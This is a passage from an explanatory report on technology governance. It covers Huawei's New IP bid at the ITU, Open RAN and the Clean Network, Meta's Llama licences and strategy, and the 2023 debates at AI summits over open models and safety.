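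Huawei's main technical complaint was about delay. Today's internet offers only best-effort delivery. Each router puts arriving packets in a queue, passes them on in turn and discards some when the queue grows too long. An e-mail program can wait for a lost packet to be sent again, but a surgeon operating a robot in another city cannot. Huawei proposed that networks guarantee a maximum end-to-end delay for a connection, which would require the routers along the path to reserve capacity and keep track of the connection.

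The internet's engineers had designed a reservation scheme of this kind in 1994, and in 1998 a looser one that sorted packets into priority classes. Neither spread across the public internet. Sharp blames the cost and complexity, especially where a connection crosses networks owned by different companies, which would have to agree on how to bill one another. Physics also limits how quickly any protocol can deliver data. The Internet Society pointed out that light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. In glass fibre it travels about 200, so a surgeon who needs a reply from a robot within a millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of it.

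Huawei also wanted addresses of varying length, so that a factory sensor, a satellite link, a service or a person could each have a suitable identifier. The sponsors wrote that without this, networks risked becoming "islands". Sharp answered that IP had always been meant to connect unlike networks, and that engineers had used it to link radio, satellite and wired networks in 1977.

The dispute over security was more political. Huawei proposed "intrinsic security", in which the network itself would check where a packet came from. According to Alex Mueller and Yoo (2023), in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, the Financial Times reported that New IP would have tracking features and a "shut up command" for blocking communications, and would "bake authoritarianism" into the internet. A command that blocks a computer flooding a hospital with junk traffic can also block a dissident's computer.

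Chinese officials wanted the ITU to have a larger role because all governments are equal there. At Wuzhen in 2015 Xi had said that decisions about cyberspace "should not be made with one party calling the shots". Luo, Huawei's vice-president for standards, spoke at an ITU forum of affordable technology for everyone and called the ITU "the global convening platform" (Luo, 2021). Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said experts from Italy, Britain, Canada and elsewhere were free to join the research on New IP (CnTechPost, *Huawei rotating chairman*, 2020).

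Opponents also described the existing system as open. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, credited the internet's success to its "open, inclusive, multistakeholder approach" in *Response to "New IP, Shaping Future Network" proposal* (2020). "Multistakeholder" means that companies, engineers and civic groups take part in decisions alongside governments. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose engineers maintain TCP/IP, lets anyone join its mailing lists without government approval. In practice, people whose employers can pay them to participate for years do most of the work, and few of those employers are in poor countries, so a small state may well feel better represented in the ITU.

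Hoffmann, Lazanski and Taylor (2020), in *Standardising the splinternet*, are among the sharpest critics of the Chinese plans, yet they concede that many in the internet's governing bodies had failed to acknowledge difficult questions of privacy and security that matter to developing countries. They also accuse Chinese delegates of borrowing Western vocabulary. Huawei had earlier promoted a "decentralized internet infrastructure", a name that an IETF research group also used. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that it would have moved control from users' devices to network operators, and China's largest operators are state-owned. Mueller and Yoo note that Beijing contradicts itself by calling cyberspace a common home when it asks for a share in running it and national territory when it defends censorship.

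In March 2020 the IETF replied to the ITU, in *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"*, that it had seen no evidence of a need for a "monolithic" redesign. It pointed out that billions of sensors and other small devices were already online, and that it had published a method for running TCP over satellites in 1999. It argued that a replacement designed from the top down would create the same islands that Huawei warned of. Nobody had formally submitted the idea to the IETF, which asked the ITU not to accept changes to IP before IETF engineers had discussed them. The IETF also said that it held the copyright in the IP specifications and controlled changes to them. Anyone may build on IP, but the IETF controls the official version. It has a good reason to do so, since two official versions could stop networks from communicating.

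Europe's telephone companies objected because of the cost. In a November 2020 position paper, their association, ETNO, feared that members would have to replace equipment before it had paid for itself (ETNO, 2020). The technical office of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, could not tell whether Huawei meant to replace IP or only to serve particular industries. It found a list of desired features but no protocol, according to the Internet Governance Project's *ICANN OCTO report on New IP* (2020).

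In July 2020 Huawei renamed the project "Future Vertical Communication Networks" and emphasised uses in factories and energy systems. The Internet Society thought the substance had not changed. Mueller and Yoo think Huawei may have realised that it could get what it most wanted with less. Two ITU study groups considered the plan that December. Hogewoning, who took part for RIPE NCC, reports in *Status update ITU discussions* (2021) that the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, the European Commission and all 27 EU members objected, as did RIPE NCC and the operators' associations. The groups work by consensus, so the proposal failed, and they could not agree to continue discussing it.

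Mueller and Yoo explain why China could not win in the ITU by gathering the votes of friendly governments, as many Western commentators had feared it would. One government's opposition is enough to stop a draft standard in a study group, so in this case equal treatment of states protected the objectors. The ITU would also lose much of its value if it dropped the consensus rule, because the World Trade Organization's rules favour national regulations that follow international standards, and a standards body that ignores consensus could lose that recognition. ITU members did vote in September 2022 to choose a successor to their Chinese secretary-general, Zhao Houlin, and elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25.

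Parts of New IP came back to the ITU in 2021 as smaller proposals, such as "polymorphic networking" and security for guaranteed-delay services. Their return could reflect a long campaign for state control or ordinary commercial persistence. Mueller and Yoo find the commercial motive at least as plausible. China already censors its internet effectively with the existing protocols. Huawei sells routers, and cheap general-purpose machines were taking over much of what specialised routers did. A network with guaranteed delay times would need more elaborate equipment in the middle, and Huawei's engineers advertised services "billable at the packet level". Mueller and Yoo's explanation is persuasive, but it does not completely answer the critics, because a government without China's elaborate system of control could have received some of the same powers ready-made, whatever Huawei intended.

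### The Clean Network

The American campaign relied on the word "trust" more than "open". In August 2020 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, extended an existing scheme for 5G traffic to telephone carriers, app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables. In *Announcing the Expansion of the Clean Network to Safeguard America's Assets* (2020), the State Department said the programme would protect Americans' privacy from "malign actors, such as the Chinese Communist Party", and was based on internationally accepted standards of digital trust. The Verge, a technology news site, called the announcement "just bluster". *The Week in Internet News* (Gross, 2020) reported that critics said Pompeo was building an American version of China's Great Firewall.

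Huawei could not meet the test by revealing more. It had let British officials inspect its source code since 2010. In 2019 the board that oversaw the inspections reported serious faults in the software but did not blame them on the Chinese state. In July 2020 Britain nevertheless ordered Huawei's equipment removed from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American chip controls made the security of Huawei's future products harder to judge. American officials worried about which government could give the supplier orders. That worry would be reasonable even if the code were perfect, because suppliers update the software for as long as the network runs.

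The Biden administration dropped the name Clean Network in 2021 but kept the restrictions on Huawei. Many allies moved slowly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring operators to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key networks within 36 months, and Germany and Spain objected, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels' plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026).

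An operator that excluded Huawei and ZTE had three large suppliers left, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. None was American, because European companies had bought the last big American makers of base stations years before.

### Open RAN

A mobile base station has a radio unit near the antenna and computers that process its signals. Together, an operator's base stations form its radio access network, or RAN. As with fibre equipment, each supplier traditionally used its own version of the link between the radio and the computers, so an operator had to buy both from the same company. Open RAN defines this link in a published specification, so that in principle an operator can buy the radio, the computers and the software from different companies.

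Operators devised Open RAN to get better prices. AT&T, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Japan's NTT Docomo and China Mobile founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018, merging an American-led effort with one led by China Mobile. Two years later, Open RAN became an answer to Huawei, which had stayed out of the alliance. In May 2020, 31 companies formed a Washington lobby group, the Open RAN Policy Coalition, whose members included Microsoft, Google, Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco and Dell. These companies sold chips, servers, software and cloud services but not complete base stations, and published interfaces would let them supply parts of one. The coalition also included small software firms such as Mavenir and Parallel Wireless, which could hardly sell to an operator tied to a single supplier. In November 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill with $750 million for 5G infrastructure, according to PISM's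 *The Clean Network Initiative as an Element of the U.S.-China Competition*. In 2022 Congress provided $1.5 billion for open and interoperable wireless equipment.

The alliance's Chinese members complicated an American policy that relied on its specifications. Nokia suspended its technical work there in August 2021, fearing penalties because some Chinese members were on the American export blacklist. It returned after the alliance changed its procedures.

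A few operators built the networks that Open RAN's supporters had described. Rakuten launched one in Japan in 2020, and Dish built one in the United States from many companies' parts. Dish's owner, EchoStar, agreed in August 2025 to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and began to give up the network. AT&T had announced a contract worth about $14 billion in December 2023 for equipment with open interfaces, and gave most of the work to Ericsson, replacing Nokia. Buying from one company is easier because, when calls drop in a network that mixes suppliers, each supplier can blame the others, and the operator has to find the fault or pay somebody who can.

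The market research firm Dell'Oro now expects open interfaces to play a large part in 5G's later years and in 6G. But it expects networks that mix suppliers to have less than 5 per cent of the market by 2030, down from its earlier forecast of 5 to 10 per cent (Tomás, *Dell'Oro raises O-RAN outlook on 5G, 6G demand*, 2026). Sales remain concentrated in a few suppliers. Five companies held 95 per cent of the world market in 2024 (IEEE ComSoc, *Dell'Oro*, 2025), and Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung held 96 per cent in the first half of 2026 (Fierce Network, *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell'Oro Group*, 2026). By a standard measure, the market in 2025 was more concentrated than at any time in ten years (TelecomLead, *Global RAN Market Stabilizes in 2025*). Open interfaces give operators some bargaining power, since they can threaten to replace part of a network without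 replacing all of it, but the old suppliers now sell most of the open equipment.

### Open interfaces and open markets

Huawei had good equipment at low prices and could expect to win most of the contracts in an open market, so it argued for one. The argument for open interfaces came from companies that made one good part but could not yet sell a complete network. Both arguments had merit, even though they served the companies making them. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, went further than most market leaders when he offered to transfer all of its 5G technology, including source code and chip designs, according to Gizmochina. No Western company is known to have accepted. A buyer would have needed Huawei's help with the designs and American permission for many of the chipmaking tools.

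In the 3G dispute of 2004, when China was behind, the Americans wanted operators to choose their own technology. By 2020 the two governments had switched positions, with the Americans telling operators abroad which suppliers to avoid and China defending the operators' freedom to choose. China's defence of that freedom had limits at home, where Ericsson's share of new 5G orders from China Mobile fell from about 11 per cent to 2 per cent after Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020.

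Operators would have gained most if Huawei could bid and contracts required an open interface, because they could then have bought its cheap radios without depending on its software. Few operators had both. In much of Africa and Asia, Huawei could bid, but operators mostly kept buying complete systems. In Britain, Sweden and the United States, governments excluded bidders faster than open interfaces brought in new ones.

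## Meta's Llama models, 2023 to April 2025

Most of the companies that lobbied for open base stations wanted to sell components for them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had a different reason for wanting open AI models. It earned its money from advertising and needed good models for its apps without having to buy them from a competitor. It was also behind OpenAI and Google. Doubters said that Meta had come late to AI and was trying to disrupt the field by releasing a powerful model for free, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024).

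### From leak to launch

Meta released the first LLaMA models in February 2023. They ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters and had a research-only licence, as The Stack reported. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and businesses could not use them. Fortune (2023) nevertheless described Meta as "making the LLaMA model open-source".

About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta asked some websites to remove the files but kept approving researchers' applications. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risk of misuse. In March the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov had already published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop, and researchers at Stanford had taught the smallest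 one to follow instructions for less than $600. The leaked Google memo that advised owning the ecosystem called Meta the clear winner, because so much unpaid work was going into a Meta design.

In April Zuckerberg told analysts that most companies training such models had business models that led them to a closed approach, and that Meta could help create an open one. If much of the industry standardised on Meta's tools, other companies' products would fit more easily with its own. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 1Q'23 Earnings Update* (2023) also quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta was "playing a different game" on infrastructure from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all rent out computing power. Meta had been giving away software such as PyTorch for years, so the leak probably did not create this strategy, but it let Meta see what outsiders would do with a good model.

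Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023, and this time most businesses could use it for free. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that it was "not a fully open source system" but was far more open than earlier releases. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, that July. The largest model matched or beat the best closed models of the time from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, according to Fortune (2024).

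### The letter and the earnings calls

Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. In it he compared AI with operating systems, where the free system Linux had overtaken companies' closed versions of Unix. He argued that developers could adapt an open model to their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. They could also run Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter model, he said, for about half the price of a closed one such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. He also wrote that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and would be safer because more people could examine them.

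In the letter, Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's own interests. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* (Shibu, 2024) reports that he described building services within Apple's limits as a formative experience and a major reason for wanting open AI. One such limit came in 2021, when Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta's finance chief estimated that this would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Many users were glad to refuse the tracking, so Apple's control of its platform did not harm everyone. But Meta could reasonably fear that an AI supplier would one day set terms for its apps in the same way.

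Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta, unlike OpenAI, would not lose its main source of income by giving its models away. He added that competition was so intense that Meta would not give up much of a lead by releasing any one model. On an earnings call a week later, Computer Weekly reported, he described models as ecosystems. Meta wanted other people to write tools for its models and chip makers to design for them, so it needed many developers to use them. Meta had given investors the same reason when it released Llama 2, telling them on a call that open-sourcing lets the industry, "including us", benefit from innovations that come from everywhere (Meta, 2023).

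In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg reasoned that Meta would save billions if outsiders found a way to run its models 10 per cent more cheaply. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, puts Meta's reported capital spending on AI at $60 billion to $65 billion. Saving a tenth of that would be worth about $6 billion, probably much more than Meta could have earned by selling the models. In January 2025 Zuckerberg also argued that as more people used Llama, chip makers and software platforms would be more likely to optimise their products for it, which would lower its running costs, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*.

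Meta did earn some money from access to the models. In July 2023 Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta should get a share of the revenue if a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama as a service, though he did not expect large sums soon. A filing in a copyright lawsuit brought by authors, unsealed in March 2025, confirmed that Meta took a percentage from some of the companies that hosted its models. So the letter's sentence was true of Meta's main business but left out an arrangement that Zuckerberg had described to investors a year earlier.

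Zuckerberg never promised to keep publishing. He told Patel that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed in some way that made release irresponsible. His business reasons for publishing also depended on Meta having strong competitors and no better use for a leading model.

### The licence, clause by clause

Anyone who accepts Llama's licence may use, copy, modify and redistribute the model anywhere in the world without paying, and owns any modifications they make. The licence then sets conditions on these rights.

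Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires a company to ask for a separate licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". In 2023 this affected rivals in social media such as TikTok and Snapchat. It also affected the big cloud companies, which is how Meta could ask them for a share of revenue. The test applies only once for each version, so a messaging company with 600 million users when Llama 3.1 came out could keep using it for free after growing to 800 million, but would then need permission for Llama 4. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the 700 million threshold.

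The clause in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences that mattered most to other AI developers banned using Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model. This ruled out distillation, which means training one model on text produced by another, usually stronger, model. A Polish start-up could build a customer-service assistant on Llama 2 itself, but could not have Llama 2 write 100,000 practice conversations and train its own model on them. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two licences, shows that Meta dropped the ban in Llama 3.1. Instead, anyone who released a model trained on Llama's outputs had to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The change suited Meta, which was by then promoting its largest model as a teacher for smaller ones, and the naming rule gave it free advertising.

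| Version | Largest model released, in parameters | Training other models on its outputs | Developers based in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 70 billion | Banned | Included |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 70 billion | Banned | Included |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 405 billion | Allowed, if the new model's name starts with "Llama" | Included |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | 90 billion | Allowed on the same condition | Excluded from the models that read images |
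| Llama 4, April 2025 | About 400 billion | Allowed on the same condition | Excluded from every model released |

The licence includes an acceptable-use policy that bans obvious crimes as well as military use, espionage, work on weapons, the unlicensed practice of law or medicine, and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company in the city of Burlington, which may not use Llama to help manage the grid.

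The European exclusion first appeared with Llama 3.2. It denies the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals living in the European Union and companies based there. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same exclusion, which covered both of the Llama 4 models released, since both were multimodal. According to Meta's FAQ, a company based outside the EU may use the models, have staff in its EU offices work on them and sell the resulting products to Europeans. A company based in the EU could therefore buy a product built on Llama 4 but not build one itself.

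Two clauses near the end of the Llama licence make the model less dependable than one under the irrevocable Apache licence. Meta may terminate the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. A user who sues anyone, claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property, also loses the licence. A newspaper that used Llama to transcribe interviews would have to stop if it sued Meta for training the model on its articles.

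It is unclear how much of this Meta could enforce. Foster calls licences of this kind a fairly weak form of contract, because the owner can usually act only after somebody has broken the terms. The law is also unsettled, and the FAQ in Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* takes no position on whether copyright covers a model's parameters.

### The openwashing charge

In 2023, the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source, though it did not dispute Meta's right to restrict competitors. The Initiative's definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of work. The 700-million-user clause discriminates against some companies, and the use policy rules out whole fields. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation said that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some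 users under some conditions". It also defended unrestricted use on practical grounds, because nobody can predict what a technology will be good for. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets.

The Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 also requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (Open Source Initiative, 2024). Developers must publish the data they can legally share, say where to find or buy other obtainable data, and describe in detail any data that nobody may share, such as medical records.

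Meta's disclosures fell well short of this. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers publish about their models, repeats Meta's general description of Llama 4's training data, which begins "A mix of publicly available". Microsoft's page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* adds that the data include public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the quantity, about 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Scout, the smaller of the two models. This information is useful, but a skilled person could not rebuild the model from it.

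Meta rejected the definition at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024), and said that no single definition of open-source AI existed. Some advocates of openness were also less strict than the initiative. OpenUK (2023), a non-profit organisation for Britain's open-technology sector, supported the Llama 2 licence as "open innovation". Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* criticised the initiative for ignoring the many freely shared models whose licences forbid harmful uses. One of these is BLOOM, a multilingual model built by an international group of volunteer researchers. The initiative thought BLOOM would probably qualify if its legal terms changed.

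In early 2025 the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeated the charge and accused Meta of "open washing". It overstated one point, saying that the newer licences barred everyone in the European Union from using the model, when the exclusion covered only multimodal models and did not affect ordinary users. It was right that the licence is not open source. Zuckerberg had put "open source" in the title of the letter, but Meta's own FAQ answers the question of whether Llama is open source by describing "a bespoke commercial license". The label had value beyond publicity because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its requirements.

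### What users could do, and who controlled them

People who used Llama often knew all this and did not mind much. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 of these, and read the threads with the most comments. One researcher labelled the themes, and the others met regularly to question the labels.

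Members whom the researchers call purists held to a strict meaning of "open source" but disagreed about what it was. Some wanted everything needed to rebuild a model, including the data. Others thought traditional licences had never required this, and compared the weights to the icons in a program, which users may replace with their own. The pragmatists cared about what they could do with a model. Few could afford to retrain a large one, so one pragmatist called its source "economically useless" and the weights far more valuable. They also noted that Meta's commercial limits were far above what an individual or a typical business would reach.

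Members had practical reasons for running models at home. Companies had changed their online models without warning and broken members' work. A member who used AI in therapy needed to keep patients' words private. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 using the cheapest online service. Others found closed models cheaper for heavy work and better at languages other than English, and complained that installation was difficult. Members also knew Meta had its own motives, including the strategy of giving away a complement to its own products, and did not consider those motives malicious as long as both sides gained.

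The study is good evidence that openwashing did not fool experienced users, but weaker evidence about anyone else. The forum took its name from Meta's model, people who gave up on local models had little reason to post there, and the researchers did not count how many members held each view. The paper also reports its sample size inconsistently, as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another. A hobbyist's satisfaction with a model's terms does not show that they suit a company in Berlin that Meta has excluded, or a ministry that needs to know whether there will be a next version.

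Foster's study covers companies that build products on other companies' models. It applies global value chain theory, which was developed to explain how brands control factories they do not own. A clothing company can dictate terms to a supplier through its orders, but a developer that gives a model away places no orders and often signs no individual contracts. Foster argues that the developer can still shape its users' choices through the licence, the technical conventions they adopt and the parts they cannot make themselves. Foster calls the motive "strategic market openness", meaning that a company opens something valuable to strengthen its position elsewhere.

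In Foster's scheme, a business that pays to use OpenAI's or Google's models online is in a "captive" relationship, because the owner controls the model, the data and the computers. A business that runs Llama through Amazon can switch to a competing model fairly easily, but it depends on Amazon's computers. A business that downloads Llama and runs it on its own computers has the most freedom, but Foster calls this "controlled openness" because the business needs a lot of skill, must obey the licence and cannot build the next version. Foster thinks openness can still help businesses and countries that are behind, because they get expensive technology for free and can learn from it.

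The study draws on published audits and earlier research, and Foster says that the categories still need testing on actual industries. Its table of licences also lists the ban on training with Llama's outputs as current, more than a year after Meta dropped it. But the scheme accounts for the fact that Meta's influence came mostly from what it would publish next. The forum's members could overlook this because they judged Llama by the copy they had, which nobody could take away.

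### Europe, California and the grants

Meta used access to Llama in its arguments with European regulators. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, at the request of Ireland's data-protection authority. The next month it said it would withhold its next multimodal model from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. In August Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the head of the Swedish company Spotify, argued in The Economist that Europe was well placed to benefit from open-source AI but that inconsistent rules were holding it back. An open letter in September, signed by Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and dozens of others, asked for quick and consistent decisions on the use of European data. Six days later Meta released Llama 3.2 but withheld its multimodal models from the EU.

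The Decoder reported that Meta justified the Llama 4 exclusion by citing "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, and noted that people could see Meta as wanting either clearer rules or weaker ones. The legal risk was real, since a company that trains a model on Facebook photographs has reason to worry about European privacy law. But the exclusion reduced that risk only partly, because Meta let American companies sell Europeans products containing the same models. It mainly affected European developers, who were well placed to complain to their governments. On 14 April 2025, after European data-protection authorities had clarified their position, Meta announced that it would start training on the public posts of adults in the EU, but it did not lift the exclusion.

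Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It argued that the bill would discourage open releases, because a developer could be liable for what other people did with a model after changing it. Members of r/LocalLLaMA similarly said that the bill's "kill switch" could not work for weights that people had already downloaded. Developers indeed cannot shut down those copies, but the later text of the bill required them to shut down only copies they controlled. Some members also suspected that companies released weights partly to make future laws pointless, which is plausible, though the study could not establish it. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

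Outside rich countries, Meta offered Llama Impact Grants, which from 2023 paid up to $500,000 each for projects in fields such as education and farming. In April 2025 it announced awards totalling over $1.5 million to ten more organisations. Such awards could be important to a small organisation, but $1.5 million was about four minutes of revenue for Meta, which took in $48.4 billion in the last three months of 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

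### Llama for national security

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers in China, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military use. They designed the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and help commanders make decisions. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. It also said that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, noted that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, a tiny amount for AI training, so ChatBIT was probably not very useful. The case still showed that Meta could not enforce its ban on military use once the weights were public.

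Three days later, the day before the US presidential election, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and national-security agencies and to the companies that work for them, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Despite the timing, Meta had probably planned the announcement before the Reuters report, because it could hardly have made arrangements with more than a dozen contractors in three days. Open weights were useful to the agencies because they could run a downloaded model on a secret network with no connection to its developer.

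Meta kept the ban on military use in its public policy but granted exceptions. In its FAQ, it invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for uses the policy forbids. The published terms equally barred the armed forces of India, Brazil and China from using Llama. In practice Meta decided which countries to exempt, as a seller of closed models would, but it had much less power than such a seller to stop the others.

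### "Open to all" and "American advantage"

Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024 had already combined the two arguments. It presented open models as a way to spread the benefits of AI around the world, and answered the objection that China would get them too. Zuckerberg argued that closing the models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a memory stick, and that it would leave universities and small companies without good models. He proposed instead to build an open ecosystem and have leading American companies work closely with their government and its allies to keep a lasting lead.

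By January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong open model, Zuckerberg was putting the second argument more strongly to investors. Fortune quoted him as saying that there would be a global open-source standard, and that "for our own national advantage it's important that it's an American standard".

The two claims are compatible. A developer in Jakarta benefits from a free model even if its spread also benefits the United States, much as Bangladeshi villagers benefited from GSM while European manufacturers collected the royalties. The national advantage would arise because engineers who learn on American models write tools that fit them, and chip makers design for them. But such an advantage implies that other countries depend on the United States, and Meta did not put it that way to foreign governments. The national advantage argument also gave Americans a reason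 to support openness only while the leading open models were American.

### Downloads and surveys

Meta reported nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models by August 2024 and a billion by March 2025. These figures are hard to interpret because a company whose servers fetch a new copy each time they restart can account for thousands of downloads, while someone who downloads a model once may use it for years or never open it. Hugging Face also hosted tens of thousands of models that outsiders had derived from Llama. These are better evidence of interest, though many had few users.

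Survey results depend on the sponsor and the questions. A Linux Foundation report that Meta commissioned, published in May 2025, found that 89 per cent of organisations using AI used some open-source AI. That could include a free tool such as PyTorch, so the figure is a poor measure of demand for Llama. In 2024 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who choose technology for American companies. It estimated that Meta had 16 per cent of business use of language models, unchanged from the year before, and that closed models had 81 per cent of the market. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so its interest was the opposite of Meta's. Both results could be accurate, since a company can build its systems with open tools and still send most of its questions to a closed model.

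### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, without releasing it. It advertised Maverick's score on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second in the rankings, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not publish. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

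Many developers found Llama 4 disappointing and moved to other open models. Less than four months after its release, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of more powerful AI (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Meta's next flagship model was closed. The Llama licences did not require Meta to publish another model, or allow it to withdraw copies that people were using within the terms.

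## Openness and safety in AI summits, UN resolutions and European law, 2023 to early 2026

When Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models are safer because more people can examine them, governments had been disputing the point since autumn 2023. In little more than two weeks that autumn, China included open-source AI in its proposals for governing the technology, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a statement defending open models.

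### Beijing, Bletchley Park and Mozilla

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 17 and 18 October 2023, according to the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), sent by China's UN mission. In the same week the United States tightened controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), called on countries to share knowledge and "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". The next two sentences opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and the disruption of the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for American sanctions. Open source entered Chinese AI diplomacy as part of a complaint about access to foreign technology.

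In the initiative, Beijing also called for AI that always remains under human control and that people can review, monitor and trace. It did not explain how a developer could trace copies of a model that others had downloaded, or promise that any Chinese company would publish anything. The request put little burden on China at the time, because the best-known open models were American.

China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the request two weeks later at Britain's AI summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Reuters quoted him as saying that countries had equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale". Chinese officials attended both days, but the British did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks, the South China Morning Post noted.

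The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration used the word "inclusive" six times but did not mention open-source models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), however, recorded a debate about them, in which some participants thought open models were particularly dangerous and others thought they would help innovation, transparency and safety research.

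Two other ideas in that summary could have affected open models more. Some participants suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and some wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The off-switch requirement would rule out open weights only if the developer had to control the switch, because a power company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can turn it off without help.

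Ten governments and the EU agreed with leading companies on a plan for testing new models before release. The companies included Meta and the French company Mistral AI, which both published model weights. China was not among the governments (UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023)).

Supporters of open models worried that this would lead to rules only large closed companies could meet. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, released the day before the summit, conceded that people could abuse open models or deploy them badly, but said the same was true of closed ones. It argued that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. It ended by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison".

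Some of the 1,821 signers had money at stake, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and three people from Mistral, one of them Cédric O, the former French digital minister. France's serving digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, signed too. But so did the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and several researchers known for criticising large technology companies. Stefano Maffulli, who ran the Open Source Initiative, signed alongside Meta's executives a few months after his organisation disputed Meta's right to call Llama 2 open source.

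### What outsiders can repair and what nobody can recall

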